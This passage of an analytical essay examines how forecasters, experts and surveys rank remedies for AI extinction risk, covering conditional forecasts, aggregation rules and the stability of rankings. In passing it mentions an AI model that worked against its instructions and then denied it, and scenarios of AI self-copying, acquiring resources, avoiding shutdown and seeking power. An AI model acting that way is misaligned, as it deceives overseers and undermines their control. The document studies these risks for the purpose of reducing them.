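A few of the 75 questions described remedies, including two that didn't get through the filter. One was about an alignment approach in which specialists could see no substantial problems. The other was about an international body that included the United States and China, checked compliance with AI standards and had leaders who understood the danger.

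Of the questions the superforecasters scored carefully, the two closest to remedies came from the platforms. OpenAI announcing by mid-2027 that it had solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence scored 0.28%, and legal limits on computing power in the United States by 2050 scored 0.13%. These low scores are poor evidence against alignment or regulation, because an announcement can be wrong and the second question excluded most rules aimed specifically at AI.

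The measure also tends to score bad news higher than good news when the baseline risk is low. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 0.25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If the event would remove the risk entirely, it scores 3.2% of the maximum. If all of the risk lies in futures where the event happens, it scores 23%. A forecaster who is already almost sure of being safe learns little from an event that removes the remaining risk. A ranking of remedies by VOI would therefore be misleading even if the interviewers had asked for remedies.

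When the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked why the experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely after AI had shut people out of ordinary life as without such an event, since that warning might frighten governments into acting. The institute answered that very few experts had judged the question, and that they may have expected this sort of harm to provoke little response or to be hard to recover from. In another of its projects, a structured debate with many of the same worried people, a warning that involved many deaths or great damage lowered their estimates. So the wording of a warning could change whether the same people thought it raised or lowered the risk.

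### Very small probabilities

The superforecasters' average of 0.25% is one chance in 400, and most people have little practice with numbers that small. A form that accepts only whole percentages would have forced most of them to choose between 0% and 1%. No later evidence can raise a probability of 0%, and if everyone had answered 1%, the group's average would have been four times as high.

People's estimates also depend on what they see just before they answer. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how many Americans die each year from various causes. Some first learned that about 50,000 died in car accidents, and others that about 1,000 died from electrocution. The first group gave higher estimates for most of the other causes, though both facts were true.

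Ezra Karger, one of McCaslin's co-authors, and other colleagues found a much bigger effect when they surveyed the public about extinction. People who answered in percentages typically put the risk from AI this century at a few per cent. People who first saw the odds of some familiar rare events and then answered in the form "1 in X" typically put it well below one in a million.

The second format may make people think about what a small number means, but its list of rare accidents also suggests that the answer belongs among them. There is no record of past extinctions to show which group's estimates were closer, so we can't tell which format is better. A survey can at least split one group at random and ask each half the question in a different format. If the baseline differs a thousandfold between the halves but the order of the candidates stays the same, the order may still be usable. Asking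 how many times more likely the catastrophe would become may also help, because people may judge a ratio better than two tiny probabilities.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check in time

Forecasters usually improve by finding out that they were wrong. In one large competition run by Good Judgment, a forecasting company, the average question stayed open for 214 days, but forecasters would have to wait decades to learn the answer to a question about 2100. McCaslin and colleagues point out that most research on accuracy covers forecasts of two years or less. Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that experts could beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some kinds of question, though they were much less accurate than over short periods. There is even less evidence about conditional forecasts, because the condition usually isn't met and the forecast then can't be tested.

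Reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Tetlock and others proposed in 2021, rewards careful thought without waiting for the outcome. The organisers recruit two groups of good forecasters and keep them apart. Each person predicts the other group's median answer and earns more for coming closer. If you believe the other group is capable and trying hard to be right, your best guess about its median is usually your best guess about the truth. In tests on questions whose answers could be checked, forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded directly for accuracy. The method also works for conditional questions whose conditions never come true, which makes it useful for comparing policies.

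This resembles the "keynesian beauty contest" that a trader complained about in Yudkowsky's market, but here the organisers choose the other judges and can pick ones with good records. The method can't correct a mistake that both groups share. It may even penalise the one person who notices the mistake, because that person will do best by predicting that everyone else will make it.

When opinions differ this much, it matters a great deal which group a forecaster is trying to match. A superforecaster trying to match the experts in the conditional trees study should have answered about 17%, but one trying to match fellow superforecasters should have answered about 0.25%. McCaslin and colleagues did ask the superforecasters to estimate the experts' answers, but they paid participants a fixed sum for finishing the survey, so nobody had a financial reason to be accurate.

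### The questions since 2024

In August 2024 the institute put some of the questions online for anyone to answer. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) series includes questions on extinction and on four of the warning signs, plus four that combine those signs with extinction. Manifold has markets on the same events. The institute hoped that larger crowds would provide better numbers, but few people took part.

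On Metaculus, 16 people had forecast on *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* by January 2025, and 12 had forecast on *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?* by October 2024. On Manifold, trades in the market on disempowerment totaled only 65 mana, and its price was the same in December 2025 as nine months earlier. Trades in the market on a shutdown had totaled 844 mana by May 2025.

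| Who | AI shuts people out of ordinary life by 2030 | Shutdown of a power-seeking AI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in the study | 37% | 54% |
| Superforecasters in the study | 16% | 38% |
| Metaculus | 7.9% | 70% |
| Manifold | 34% | 66% |

The platforms' probabilities are fairly close for the shutdown and far apart for the other event, but so few people were involved that neither the agreement nor the disagreement means much.

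The platforms' version of the question about a million deaths differs from the study's. In the study, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that AI would kill over a million people and that the response would also be ineffective. Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) assumes such a disaster and covers only whether the response would be insufficient, which forecasters put at 69% in December 2024. The two figures are compatible, and together they would imply about a 9% chance of the disaster itself.

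In Manifold's market *Conditional on the following events*, traders estimate the risk of extinction given each event. By May 2026, its trading volume was only 230 mana.

| Event | Risk of extinction if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| People shut out of ordinary life by 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Deep learning revenue keeps doubling | 13% | 5% |
| Shutdown of a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 45% | 13% |

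These prices fail the kind of check that the study applied to its forecasters. A person's baseline must lie between the risk if an event happens and the risk if it doesn't. The second row therefore implies a baseline between 5% and 13%, and the third implies one between 13% and 45%. Both can be right only if the baseline is exactly 13%, revenue is certain to keep doubling, and nobody will ever shut down a power-seeking AI. On a busy market, somebody would profit from correcting this inconsistency, but this market pays only a small amount of play money, and not until 2100.

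Manifold had apparently settled none of these events by May 2026. The question about deceptive AI, which neither platform took over, may already have an answer. The study's short summary of it mentions a costly incident, but the full wording allows a yes in three ways, one of which requires only that a leading company publicly report that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. OpenAI came close to this in December 2024, four months after the study appeared, when it published tests in which its model o1 worked against its instructions and then denied it. The superforecasters had said that a yes would, on average, roughly triple their estimates of the risk. Few of them would probably have done so because of a few paragraphs in a company's safety document, so they were probably imagining something much more alarming when they answered.

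## Combining the judgments of people who disagree

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether worried experts and sceptical forecasters disagree about AI only because they have never listened to each other for long enough. In April and May 2023 the institute ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to establish where they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

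Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists. The organisers found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and expected them to put the risk above 10%. Catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

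Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, both groups could state the other side's best arguments well. But the sceptics' median estimate rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to that fall. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

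In theory, this shouldn't happen. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites a theorem by Robert Aumann, who showed that perfectly rational people must agree if they started with the same beliefs and each knows what the others now think. But according to the paper, real people probably don't start with the same beliefs, and these participants clearly didn't. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Both observations are true, and it is hard to see what argument could show which is the better starting point.

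### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for events that might change people's minds by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and chose four for forecasts of about an hour each. They then calculated each question's "value of discrimination", which measures how much two people should expect their disagreement to shrink once they know the answer.

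The best question was whether METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The effect on a typical pair of opponents, under the aliases Blake and Yael, was as follows.

| | Blake's risk | Yael's risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
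| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Between them, the two gave the finding about a 22% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would shrink the expected gap by about 5%, to 21.5 points. (A plain weighted average of the figures in the table gives 21.7, and the researchers' logarithmic scale may account for the difference.)

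Blake and Yael would also be further apart if the testers found the dangerous abilities. They expect to converge only because Yael would worry somewhat less if the testers didn't find them. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake to the finding, going from 0.1% to 1%, but gave it only a 1% chance. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a one in ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, so the sceptics could not have expected any question to move them far.

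Some questions would widen the gap. One was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimates of the risk had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant would cut their own estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs.

### Different lists, different orders

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Their top five questions had nothing else in common. The sceptics' other questions were about lethal technologies, AI interfering in an election, developers shutting down a power-seeking AI, and an international safety body. The concerned group's were about war between major powers, METR's tests and a solution to the alignment problem. If each group had written its own list, there might have been hardly any entries to compare.

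Some of the shared questions described possible remedies, which can be ranked by the risk that would remain. The table shows each group's median answers for six developments by 2030.

| Development | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A theoretical solution to alignment that experts accept | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
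| A capable language model that provably never describes violence | 10% | 8% | 5% | 0.10% |
| An enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 3% | 0.09% |
| Investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 10% | 5% | 0.05% |
| An international safety body that includes the US and China | 25% | 17% | 15% | 0.10% |
| US law requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% | 10% | 0.10% |

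The concerned group ranked the alignment solution first by a wide margin, while the sceptics thought it would make no difference. The sceptics ranked the fall in investment first, because many of them expected AI to become dangerous only after 2100 and a slowdown would make that delay more likely. Four of the six developments left the sceptics' estimate unchanged. Averaging these columns would almost reproduce the concerned group's ranking, because the sceptics' change of 0.05 points is negligible next to the concerned group's change of 23.

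These figures mostly measure what participants would infer from each event, which can differ from the effect of causing it. The alignment entry also relied on a panel of experts whom the concerned group would choose, so the sceptics were understandably unimpressed.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, divides their premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The definitional ones are worth settling first, because they may not reflect any disagreement about AI. A LessWrong reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to its focus on extinction, which they thought perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

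The participants' answers partly support the objection. The two groups' medians were 32% and 1% for the chance that, at some point before 2100, AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. They were 40% and 30% when the question covered the next thousand years and also counted a halving of the population or a severe fall in human well-being. The groups therefore disagree much more about when things might go badly, and how badly, than about whether they will. Combining their rankings for 2100 would mix their disagreement about timing with their disagreement about remedies.

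### Surveys with many candidates

A survey can cover more people than a collaboration, but the judges give each candidate less thought. An early example is the survey behind *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, which Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues summarise in *New Survey*. They asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about safety practices, and found overwhelming support for many, including outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. This is useful to a legislator who wants to know which practices would be uncontroversial, but much less useful for a ranking, because the differences between items are small when nearly everybody supports nearly all of them.

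In late 2022, Rethink Priorities invited 229 people to take its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, and 107 replied. It chose people it thought knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, which gives great weight to the distant future. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals that were more specific than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but broader than a single project.

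That question suits a funder, but the answers combine several judgments. One person might oppose funding a goal because it would be harmful, while another might like the goal but think it already has enough money. Readers can't tell from the ratings how much risk either person expected the goal to remove. Rethink Priorities also left the findings out of its announcement and at first shared them only on request, which made it harder for outsiders to examine the ranking.

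In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, the 76 experts rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of the four risks. They had to assume that the law required the measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator was watching. These assumptions leave out most of what might go wrong with a regulation.

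The researchers singled out eight measures. For each one, the percentages below give the lowest and highest share of experts, across the different risks, who agreed it would be effective.

| Measure | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70% | 86% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66% | 75% |
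| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63% | 83% |
| Outside audits before release | 62% | 87% |
| Company structures focused on risk, such as a board risk committee | 59% | 79% |
| Limits on risk that force a halt if a company crosses them | 51% | 78% |
| Filtering what goes into and comes out of a model | 51% | 84% |

Incident reporting ranks first in both columns, tied with risk assessments in the first. Whistleblower protection ranks third of the eight measures by lowest agreement but last by highest. Filtering ties for last by lowest agreement but ranks fourth by highest. So someone who wants a measure that helps a little with every risk would choose differently from someone worried about one risk.

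The experts also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together. Audits appeared in almost two-thirds of the selections, more than any other measure. A ban on high-stakes uses of AI ranked higher than when measures were rated separately, while access to models for outside researchers ranked lower. These selections are more useful than separate ratings to anyone assembling a package of laws, because two measures that are excellent separately may do much the same job.

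Neither result shows how large the experts expected the effects to be. A measure could get 100% agreement if every expert thought it would work but reduce the risk only slightly, while one that half the experts thought would end the danger and half thought useless would get 50%.

The studies also seem to contradict each other about testing, though both could be right. In the larger survey, at least 70% of the experts thought that risk assessments before release would effectively reduce each of four kinds of risk. But the median concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration put the chance of existential catastrophe at 21% whether or not American law required testing, and the question about testing was one of six that had no value of information for the median person in either group. The four risks in the larger survey included bias and damage to elections, and good assessments might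 greatly reduce those risks while hardly changing the risk of extinction.

| Study | Who answered | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | 51 experts | Support for safety practices |
| Rethink Priorities | 107 of 229 invited | Feelings about funding 53 goals |
| *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* | 76 of 303 invited | Whether 27 measures would reduce four risks if well enforced |
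| Rosenberg and colleagues | 22 recruits | Risk of existential catastrophe if each event happened |

There is no sensible way to merge these into one ranking. The different answers about testing suggest an easy improvement, which is to ask the same few questions in each new survey so that readers can tell how much of a difference comes from the judges and how much from the criterion.

### Means, medians and odds

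Even when all the judges answer the same question, the ranking can depend on how we combine their answers. Suppose seven judges say that a halt would leave a 10% risk and one says 90%. The mean is 20% and the median is 10%. If all eight say that an alignment method would leave a 15% risk, the halt ranks first by the median but second by the mean.

A third rule is the geometric mean of odds, which Rosenberg and colleagues used to combine Blake's and Yael's chances for METR's finding. It turns each probability p into odds, multiplies the odds of all n judges together, takes the nth root and turns the result back into a probability:

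odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

combined probability = combined odds ÷ (1 + combined odds)

For the halt, the geometric mean of odds is about 16%. It is very sensitive to answers near zero. One sceptic in the collaboration put the risk at 0.0000001%. If that person replaced the judge who said 90%, the mean would be 8.75% and the median would still be 10%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to about 1.1%.

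The mean suits somebody who thinks each judge is equally likely to be right about the world. If there is a one in eight chance that the halt leaves a 90% risk, that chance ought to count. The median protects better against mistakes. One sceptic in the collaboration, for example, changed a forecast only to correct a typing error. Neither rule describes a group well when it is split into two factions. At the end of the collaboration, the highest answer among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the median of all 22 answers fell between the factions, at 2.2%. The mean was about 12%. With 20 sceptics, two concerned participants and the same group averages, the mean would have been 2.6%.

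Medians can also produce a set of answers that no consistent person could hold, because each median may come from a different person. On the ten-minute version of the METR question, the concerned group's median chance of a yes was 40%, with a 20% risk of catastrophe after a yes and 12% after a no. Together, these figures imply a baseline risk of 15.2%, but the group's median baseline was at least 20% at both the start and the end of the project.

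Averaging each column before multiplying causes a similar problem. One judge might give a treaty a 60% chance of happening but think it useless, while another thinks it would cut the risk by 20 points but has no chance of happening. Both would expect it to contribute nothing, but their average chance of 30% and average effect of 10 points multiply to a contribution of 3 points. It is safer to calculate each judge's score before combining the scores.

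All these rules treat a well-supported 20% and a wild guess of 20% as the same answer. A brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for a risk and how strong it is against. The answers give a range from belief, which is the support for the risk, to plausibility, which is 100% minus the support against it. Someone who puts the support for a catastrophe at 15% and against it at 75% has a range of 15% to 25%. Someone with 5% for and 40% against has a range of 5% to 60%. Further research is much more worthwhile in the second case, even if both people would have said "about 20%" when pressed for one number.

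### Voting on the order

Judges who dislike giving probabilities can rank the developments instead, but someone must then count the rankings like votes. This can cause problems even with only three judges. The figures below show the risk each judge expects to remain after each development.

| Judge | Halt | Method | Audits | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 4% | 17% | Halt, method, audits |
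| Second | 12% | 5% | 8% | Method, audits, halt |
| Third | 10% | 11% | 9% | Audits, halt, method |
| Mean | 8% | 6.7% | 11.3% | Method, halt, audits |

Two of the three judges prefer the halt to the method, two prefer the method to the audits, and two prefer the audits to the halt, so the majority's preferences are circular. If a chair holds a vote between two options and then between the winner and the third, the result depends on which pair comes first. The audits win if the first vote is between the halt and the method, but the halt wins if the first vote is between the method and the audits.

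The Borda count avoids this by giving points for each position. With three candidates, first place earns two points, second earns one and third earns none. Here, all three tie. But a candidate with no chance of winning can change who wins. Suppose three judges rank the halt first, the method second and the audits third, while two rank the method first, the audits second and the halt third. The method wins by 7 points to the halt's 6. If the audits are removed, the halt beats the method by three votes to two, although no judge has changed how they rank those two.

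The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of difficulty is unavoidable. With three or more candidates, no rule can turn every possible set of individual orders into a consistent group order while meeting three conditions:

1. If every judge prefers one candidate to another, so does the group.
2. The group's order of two candidates depends only on how the judges order those two.
3. No single judge always gets their way.

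Majority voting gives no consistent order in the circular example, and the Borda count breaks the second condition. But if the judges can place the candidates on the same line, say from least to most restrictive, and each likes a candidate less the further it is from their favourite, an odd number of judges will always produce a consistent majority order. So Arrow's theorem does not mean that every panel will run into a circle, or that all group rankings are arbitrary.

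The theorem also covers only rules that use each judge's order and ignore the size of the differences. The means in the table use the sizes, so they give a consistent order, and removing the audits would not affect the comparison between the other two. Averaging works here because a 10% risk of a well-defined event means the same thing whoever says it. "Strongly agree" may mean different things to different people, so averaging such ratings needs more caution. The mean also has a drawback, which is that the first judge puts the method 13 points ahead of the audits and so influences that comparison more than anyone else. On balance, probabilities are worth the effort of collecting, and votes are a reasonable fallback when the judges can't give them.

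### Choosing the judges

No formula for combining judgments can make up for a badly chosen panel. The people who know most about AI risk often entered the field because they were worried about it, so a survey of specialists may mainly reflect this self-selection.

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 1,000 computer scientists study the arguments carefully. A hundred conclude that the risk is 30%, and the other 900 conclude that it is 1%, so the average is 3.9%. Half of the first group go to work on AI safety, as do 18 of the second. A survey of AI safety researchers would then find an average of about 22%. Everyone has reasoned honestly and reported their beliefs accurately, but the survey has missed most of the people who considered the arguments and were not persuaded.

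The real surveys are open to this problem to different degrees. Rethink Priorities approached people in a field that mostly attracts worried people. Only a quarter of those invited to take part in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* did so, and the researchers suspect that the most concerned were the most likely to reply. People in industry received 17% of the invitations but made up less than half that share of the panel, although they probably know the most about whether a measure would work inside a company. Only about 12% of respondents lived outside the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, so the panel is a poor basis for judging anything that depends on China.

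Knowing less about AI doesn't make someone a better judge of its risks, and some specialists are worried because they understand something that others don't. One way to check is to have people who are not worried study the subject and see whether they become worried. The adversarial collaboration came fairly close to doing this, and its sceptics hardly changed their minds after 80 hours. This is evidence against the idea that anyone who understands the arguments will accept them. But the organisers had chosen people who were already sceptical after an earlier tournament, which probably excluded anyone easily persuaded.

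A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum went further and argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so one that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is probably not an exception. The reader also thought safety researchers had more reason to be biased, because if they are right they may be among the most important people in history. Another reader explained the long arguments more charitably, saying that anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that it never has.

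The first reader is right about the danger of bias, but the superforecasters' records are weaker evidence than they seem. Superforecasters earned those records mostly on political questions that could be settled within two years. In the tournament that preceded the collaboration, they expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters' error was twice as large as the experts'. This is only one question, and it concerns what AI can do. Worry might distort experts' judgment more when the question is how dangerous AI is.

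Different parts of a ranking also call for different judges. Alignment researchers can judge well how much risk a technical method would leave, but they have no special knowledge of whether the American Senate would ratify a treaty. A diplomat might be a good judge of the treaty's chances and have no idea whether it would work. If each group estimates only what it knows about, the treaty's score combines estimates from both, so they need to agree on exactly what the treaty says before either group answers.

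## Testing whether the order is stable

A ranking that puts an alignment method first and audits second doesn't show how close the two are. Whoever made it can find out by changing the judges, then the numbers, then the wording of the entries, and finally the criterion. The order fails a test if a reasonable change puts a different candidate first.

### Changing the judges

Suppose eight judges estimate how many percentage points each of two candidates would take off the risk. The judges put the first candidate's lead at 12, 9, 3, 3, −1, −2, −3 and −5 points. The average lead is 2 points, although half the judges prefer the second candidate. The standard deviation, which measures how widely these leads are spread, is 6 points.

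The standard error shows how much the average would typically vary from one panel of eight to another:

standard error = 6 ÷ √8 = 2.1 points

The lead is therefore 0.94 standard errors. If such averages are normally distributed and there was no prior reason to favor either candidate, the order has about an 83% chance of being right. That falls to about 81% after allowing for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only eight answers. With the same lead and spread, it would take about 25 judges to reach 95%.

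"Right" means only that a huge panel of similar people would agree with the order. If they all share a mistake, adding more people like them to the panel won't reveal it.

Resampling the answers, as in the conditional trees study, gives a similar test that doesn't assume they follow a bell curve. If a computer repeatedly draws eight judges at random from these eight, allowing repeats, the first candidate stays ahead about five times out of six. An even simpler test is to remove judges by hand. Dropping the one who answered 12 cuts the lead to 0.6 points, and dropping the two most enthusiastic judges puts the second candidate ahead by 0.8.

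Even a large panel can produce an unstable ranking if the candidates are close enough. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed which version of GPT-4 came first. In both votes, the version originally ranked second had lost to a much less prominent model.

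Expert panels can disagree even when they judge the same things. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) cites a Finnish study in which two panels scored the same research proposals. Their agreement was 0.23, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Other work cited in the paper found that detecting small differences reliably would take 100 or more reviewers per proposal, and few surveys about AI risk have that many judges in total.

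### Changing the numbers

The second test is to move each estimate through its plausible range and see when the order changes. In the earlier example, with a baseline of 20%, the method's expected contribution was 1.8 points, the audits' was 1.5 and the halt's was 0.32. The ranges below are invented but fairly modest.

| Estimate | Value used | Plausible range | Audits overtake the method if it is |
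|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the method | 15% | 5–30% | Below 12.5% |
| Risk after the method | 8% | 4–14% | Above 10% |
| Chance of audits | 50% | 30–70% | Above 60% |
| Risk after audits | 17% | 15–19% | Below 16.4% |

Any one of the four can swap the top two places. The halt's position is much more stable, because raising its chance from 2% to 5% increases its contribution to only 0.8 points. The ranking is therefore fairly good evidence that the halt comes last by expected contribution, but hardly any evidence that the method comes first.

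Changing one number at a time can miss reversals that appear only when two numbers change. If the method's chance is 14% and the audits' is 57%, the audits lead by 1.71 to 1.68, although neither change alone would put them first. Some numbers should also change together because they are related. Raising only the baseline, to 21%, puts the audits first, but a judge who became more pessimistic about AI would presumably also expect more risk to remain after each candidate.

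### Changing the wording and the criterion

To test the effect of wording, the organiser can give half the judges one version of an entry and half another. With only four judges per version and the same spread of 6 points, the wording would have to shift the lead by about 8 points to be distinguishable from noise. An organiser with a small panel would do better to ask the same judges again a few weeks later, in different words.

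If the judges' answers are consistent probabilities, splitting and merging entries only requires adding shares together, so no new judges are needed. The order fails the test if it depends on how someone happened to divide the list, as it did with Yudkowsky's stories.

The choice of criterion can change the order more than anything else. In the earlier example, no pair of developments kept the same order under all four criteria. The method ranked above the audits under three criteria and above the halt under three, while the halt and the audits each ranked above the other under two.

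*Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) ranks societies by a measure of welfare that includes an adjustable number, whose value people may disagree about. Its "combined sets" follow a strict rule that places one society ahead of another only if it is clearly ahead at every value of that number within a chosen range. Under the same rule, all three AI candidates would be tied.

That rule is too strict for someone with a definite purpose. A funder who wants the largest reduction per dollar should not care that the halt ranks first on residual risk. The rule is more appropriate for a ranking that many people will use for different purposes. It is also more appropriate for choices within a criterion, such as whether removal means getting below 1% or 6%, and for arbitrary scoring choices like those in the conditional trees study.

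### Intervals for ranks

A long ranking is less likely to be right than any single pair in it. Ten candidates form nine neighbouring pairs, and the ranking is right only if all nine are in the correct order. If each pair has an 83% chance of being right, and the pairs are independent, the whole ranking has a 0.83⁹ chance, or about 19%. The real chance is probably lower, because neighbouring pairs share a candidate. Overestimating that candidate makes it more likely to rank correctly above the one below it, but also more likely to rank wrongly above the one that should beat it.

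One can instead give each candidate a range of ranks. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) explain how in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*. They use the example of ranking five areas of the United States by how well children from poor families do later in life.

| Area | Estimate | Standard error | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
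| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2–4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2–4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2–5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4–5 |

To get Trenton's range, they calculate the difference between Trenton and each other area, and put an interval around each difference. The intervals are wide enough that all four contain the true differences at once with 95% confidence. Linton is clearly better than Trenton, because the whole interval lies on one side of zero. Albany is clearly worse. The intervals for Gordon and Jordan include zero, so either could be above or below Trenton. The range follows by counting:

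best possible rank = 1 + number of areas clearly better

worst possible rank = total number of areas − number clearly worse

For Trenton, this gives 1 + 1 = 2 and 5 − 1 = 4.

A range calculated for Trenton alone applies only to Trenton. To trust every range in the table at once, a reader needs intervals calculated for all the pairs together. These are usually wider, though in this example they give the same ranks. A funder may only want to know which areas could be at the top. Only Linton could be first, but four of the five areas could be in the top two.

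Resampling the judges many times is a good way to see whether the order of a pair is fragile, but the range of ranks each area receives isn't a substitute for proper intervals based on the differences. Mogstad and colleagues show that when items are nearly tied, these ranges fail to include the true rank too often, and the problem gets worse as the list gets longer.

With the eight judges, a 95% interval for the difference between the two candidates runs from about −3 to 7 points, so either could be first. The lead would have to exceed 5 points to establish which is first, and a longer list would require a larger lead. *csranks* (Morgen and Wilhelm, 2024) provides R software for these calculations. The method's guarantees apply to large samples, so the results with eight judges are rough.

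Intervals can be too wide for a ranking to be useful, even when something can still be learned about the subject. The American ranking was informative for the 50 most populous areas, but when it included every area, it could rarely show whether a given place was relatively good or bad. An experiment in and around Seattle helped poor families move to neighbourhoods in the top third of a similar ranking. Mogstad and colleagues found that those neighbourhoods were not statistically better than the rest, so nobody can be confident that the families moved somewhere with better prospects.

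### Why the winner disappoints

Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest one is usually too high. Suppose that five candidates would each cut the risk by exactly 5 points, and that each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The candidate with the largest positive error will rank first. The largest of five such errors averages 1.16 standard deviations, so the top estimate would average about 7.4 points. A longer list inflates the top estimate further, to an average of about 9.3 points with 30 equally good candidates.

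James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* (2006). It resembles the winner's curse in auctions for contracts, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the costs. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the example of second dates that are less exciting than first ones.

The effect shrinks as the candidates become easier to tell apart. In a correction to the original figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) give results for three options with equally spaced true values. The gap between adjacent values and the disappointment are both measured in standard deviations of the noise.

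| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper had put the disappointment at a gap of 1 at only 0.22, until a reader noticed the mistake.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the curse makes people too optimistic about the option they choose but doesn't necessarily make it a bad choice. That is right when all the estimates are equally noisy, because the top candidate is still the best bet. It is much less reassuring for AI risk, where some candidates have decades of precedent in other industries and others exist only in blog posts. Noisier estimates are more likely to be far too high, so speculative ideas tend to rise to the top of the list.

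Smith and Winkler's remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it:

adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior average

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

The prior average is what a typical candidate achieves, τ is how widely the true effects vary between candidates, and s is the noise in the estimate. In the example with five identical candidates, τ is zero, so w is zero and all the estimates correctly shrink to 5.

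Nobody knows the prior. Suppose judges estimate that a familiar candidate would cut the risk by 7 points, with noise of 1, and an untried one by 9, with noise of 4.

| Prior average | Spread of true effects (τ) | Familiar candidate | Untried candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | – | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 6 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| 0 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.2 |

The untried candidate is first in two rows and second in the other two. Somebody ranking hospitals can estimate τ from thousands of past results, but no one has observed how much a treaty on AI reduced the risk of catastrophe. Shrinkage also deals poorly with errors that all the judges share. Shrinking with a debatable prior is still better than using the raw estimates, which amounts to assuming that candidates vary without limit. But anyone who does this should publish the prior and try at least one other.

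### Candidates that need each other

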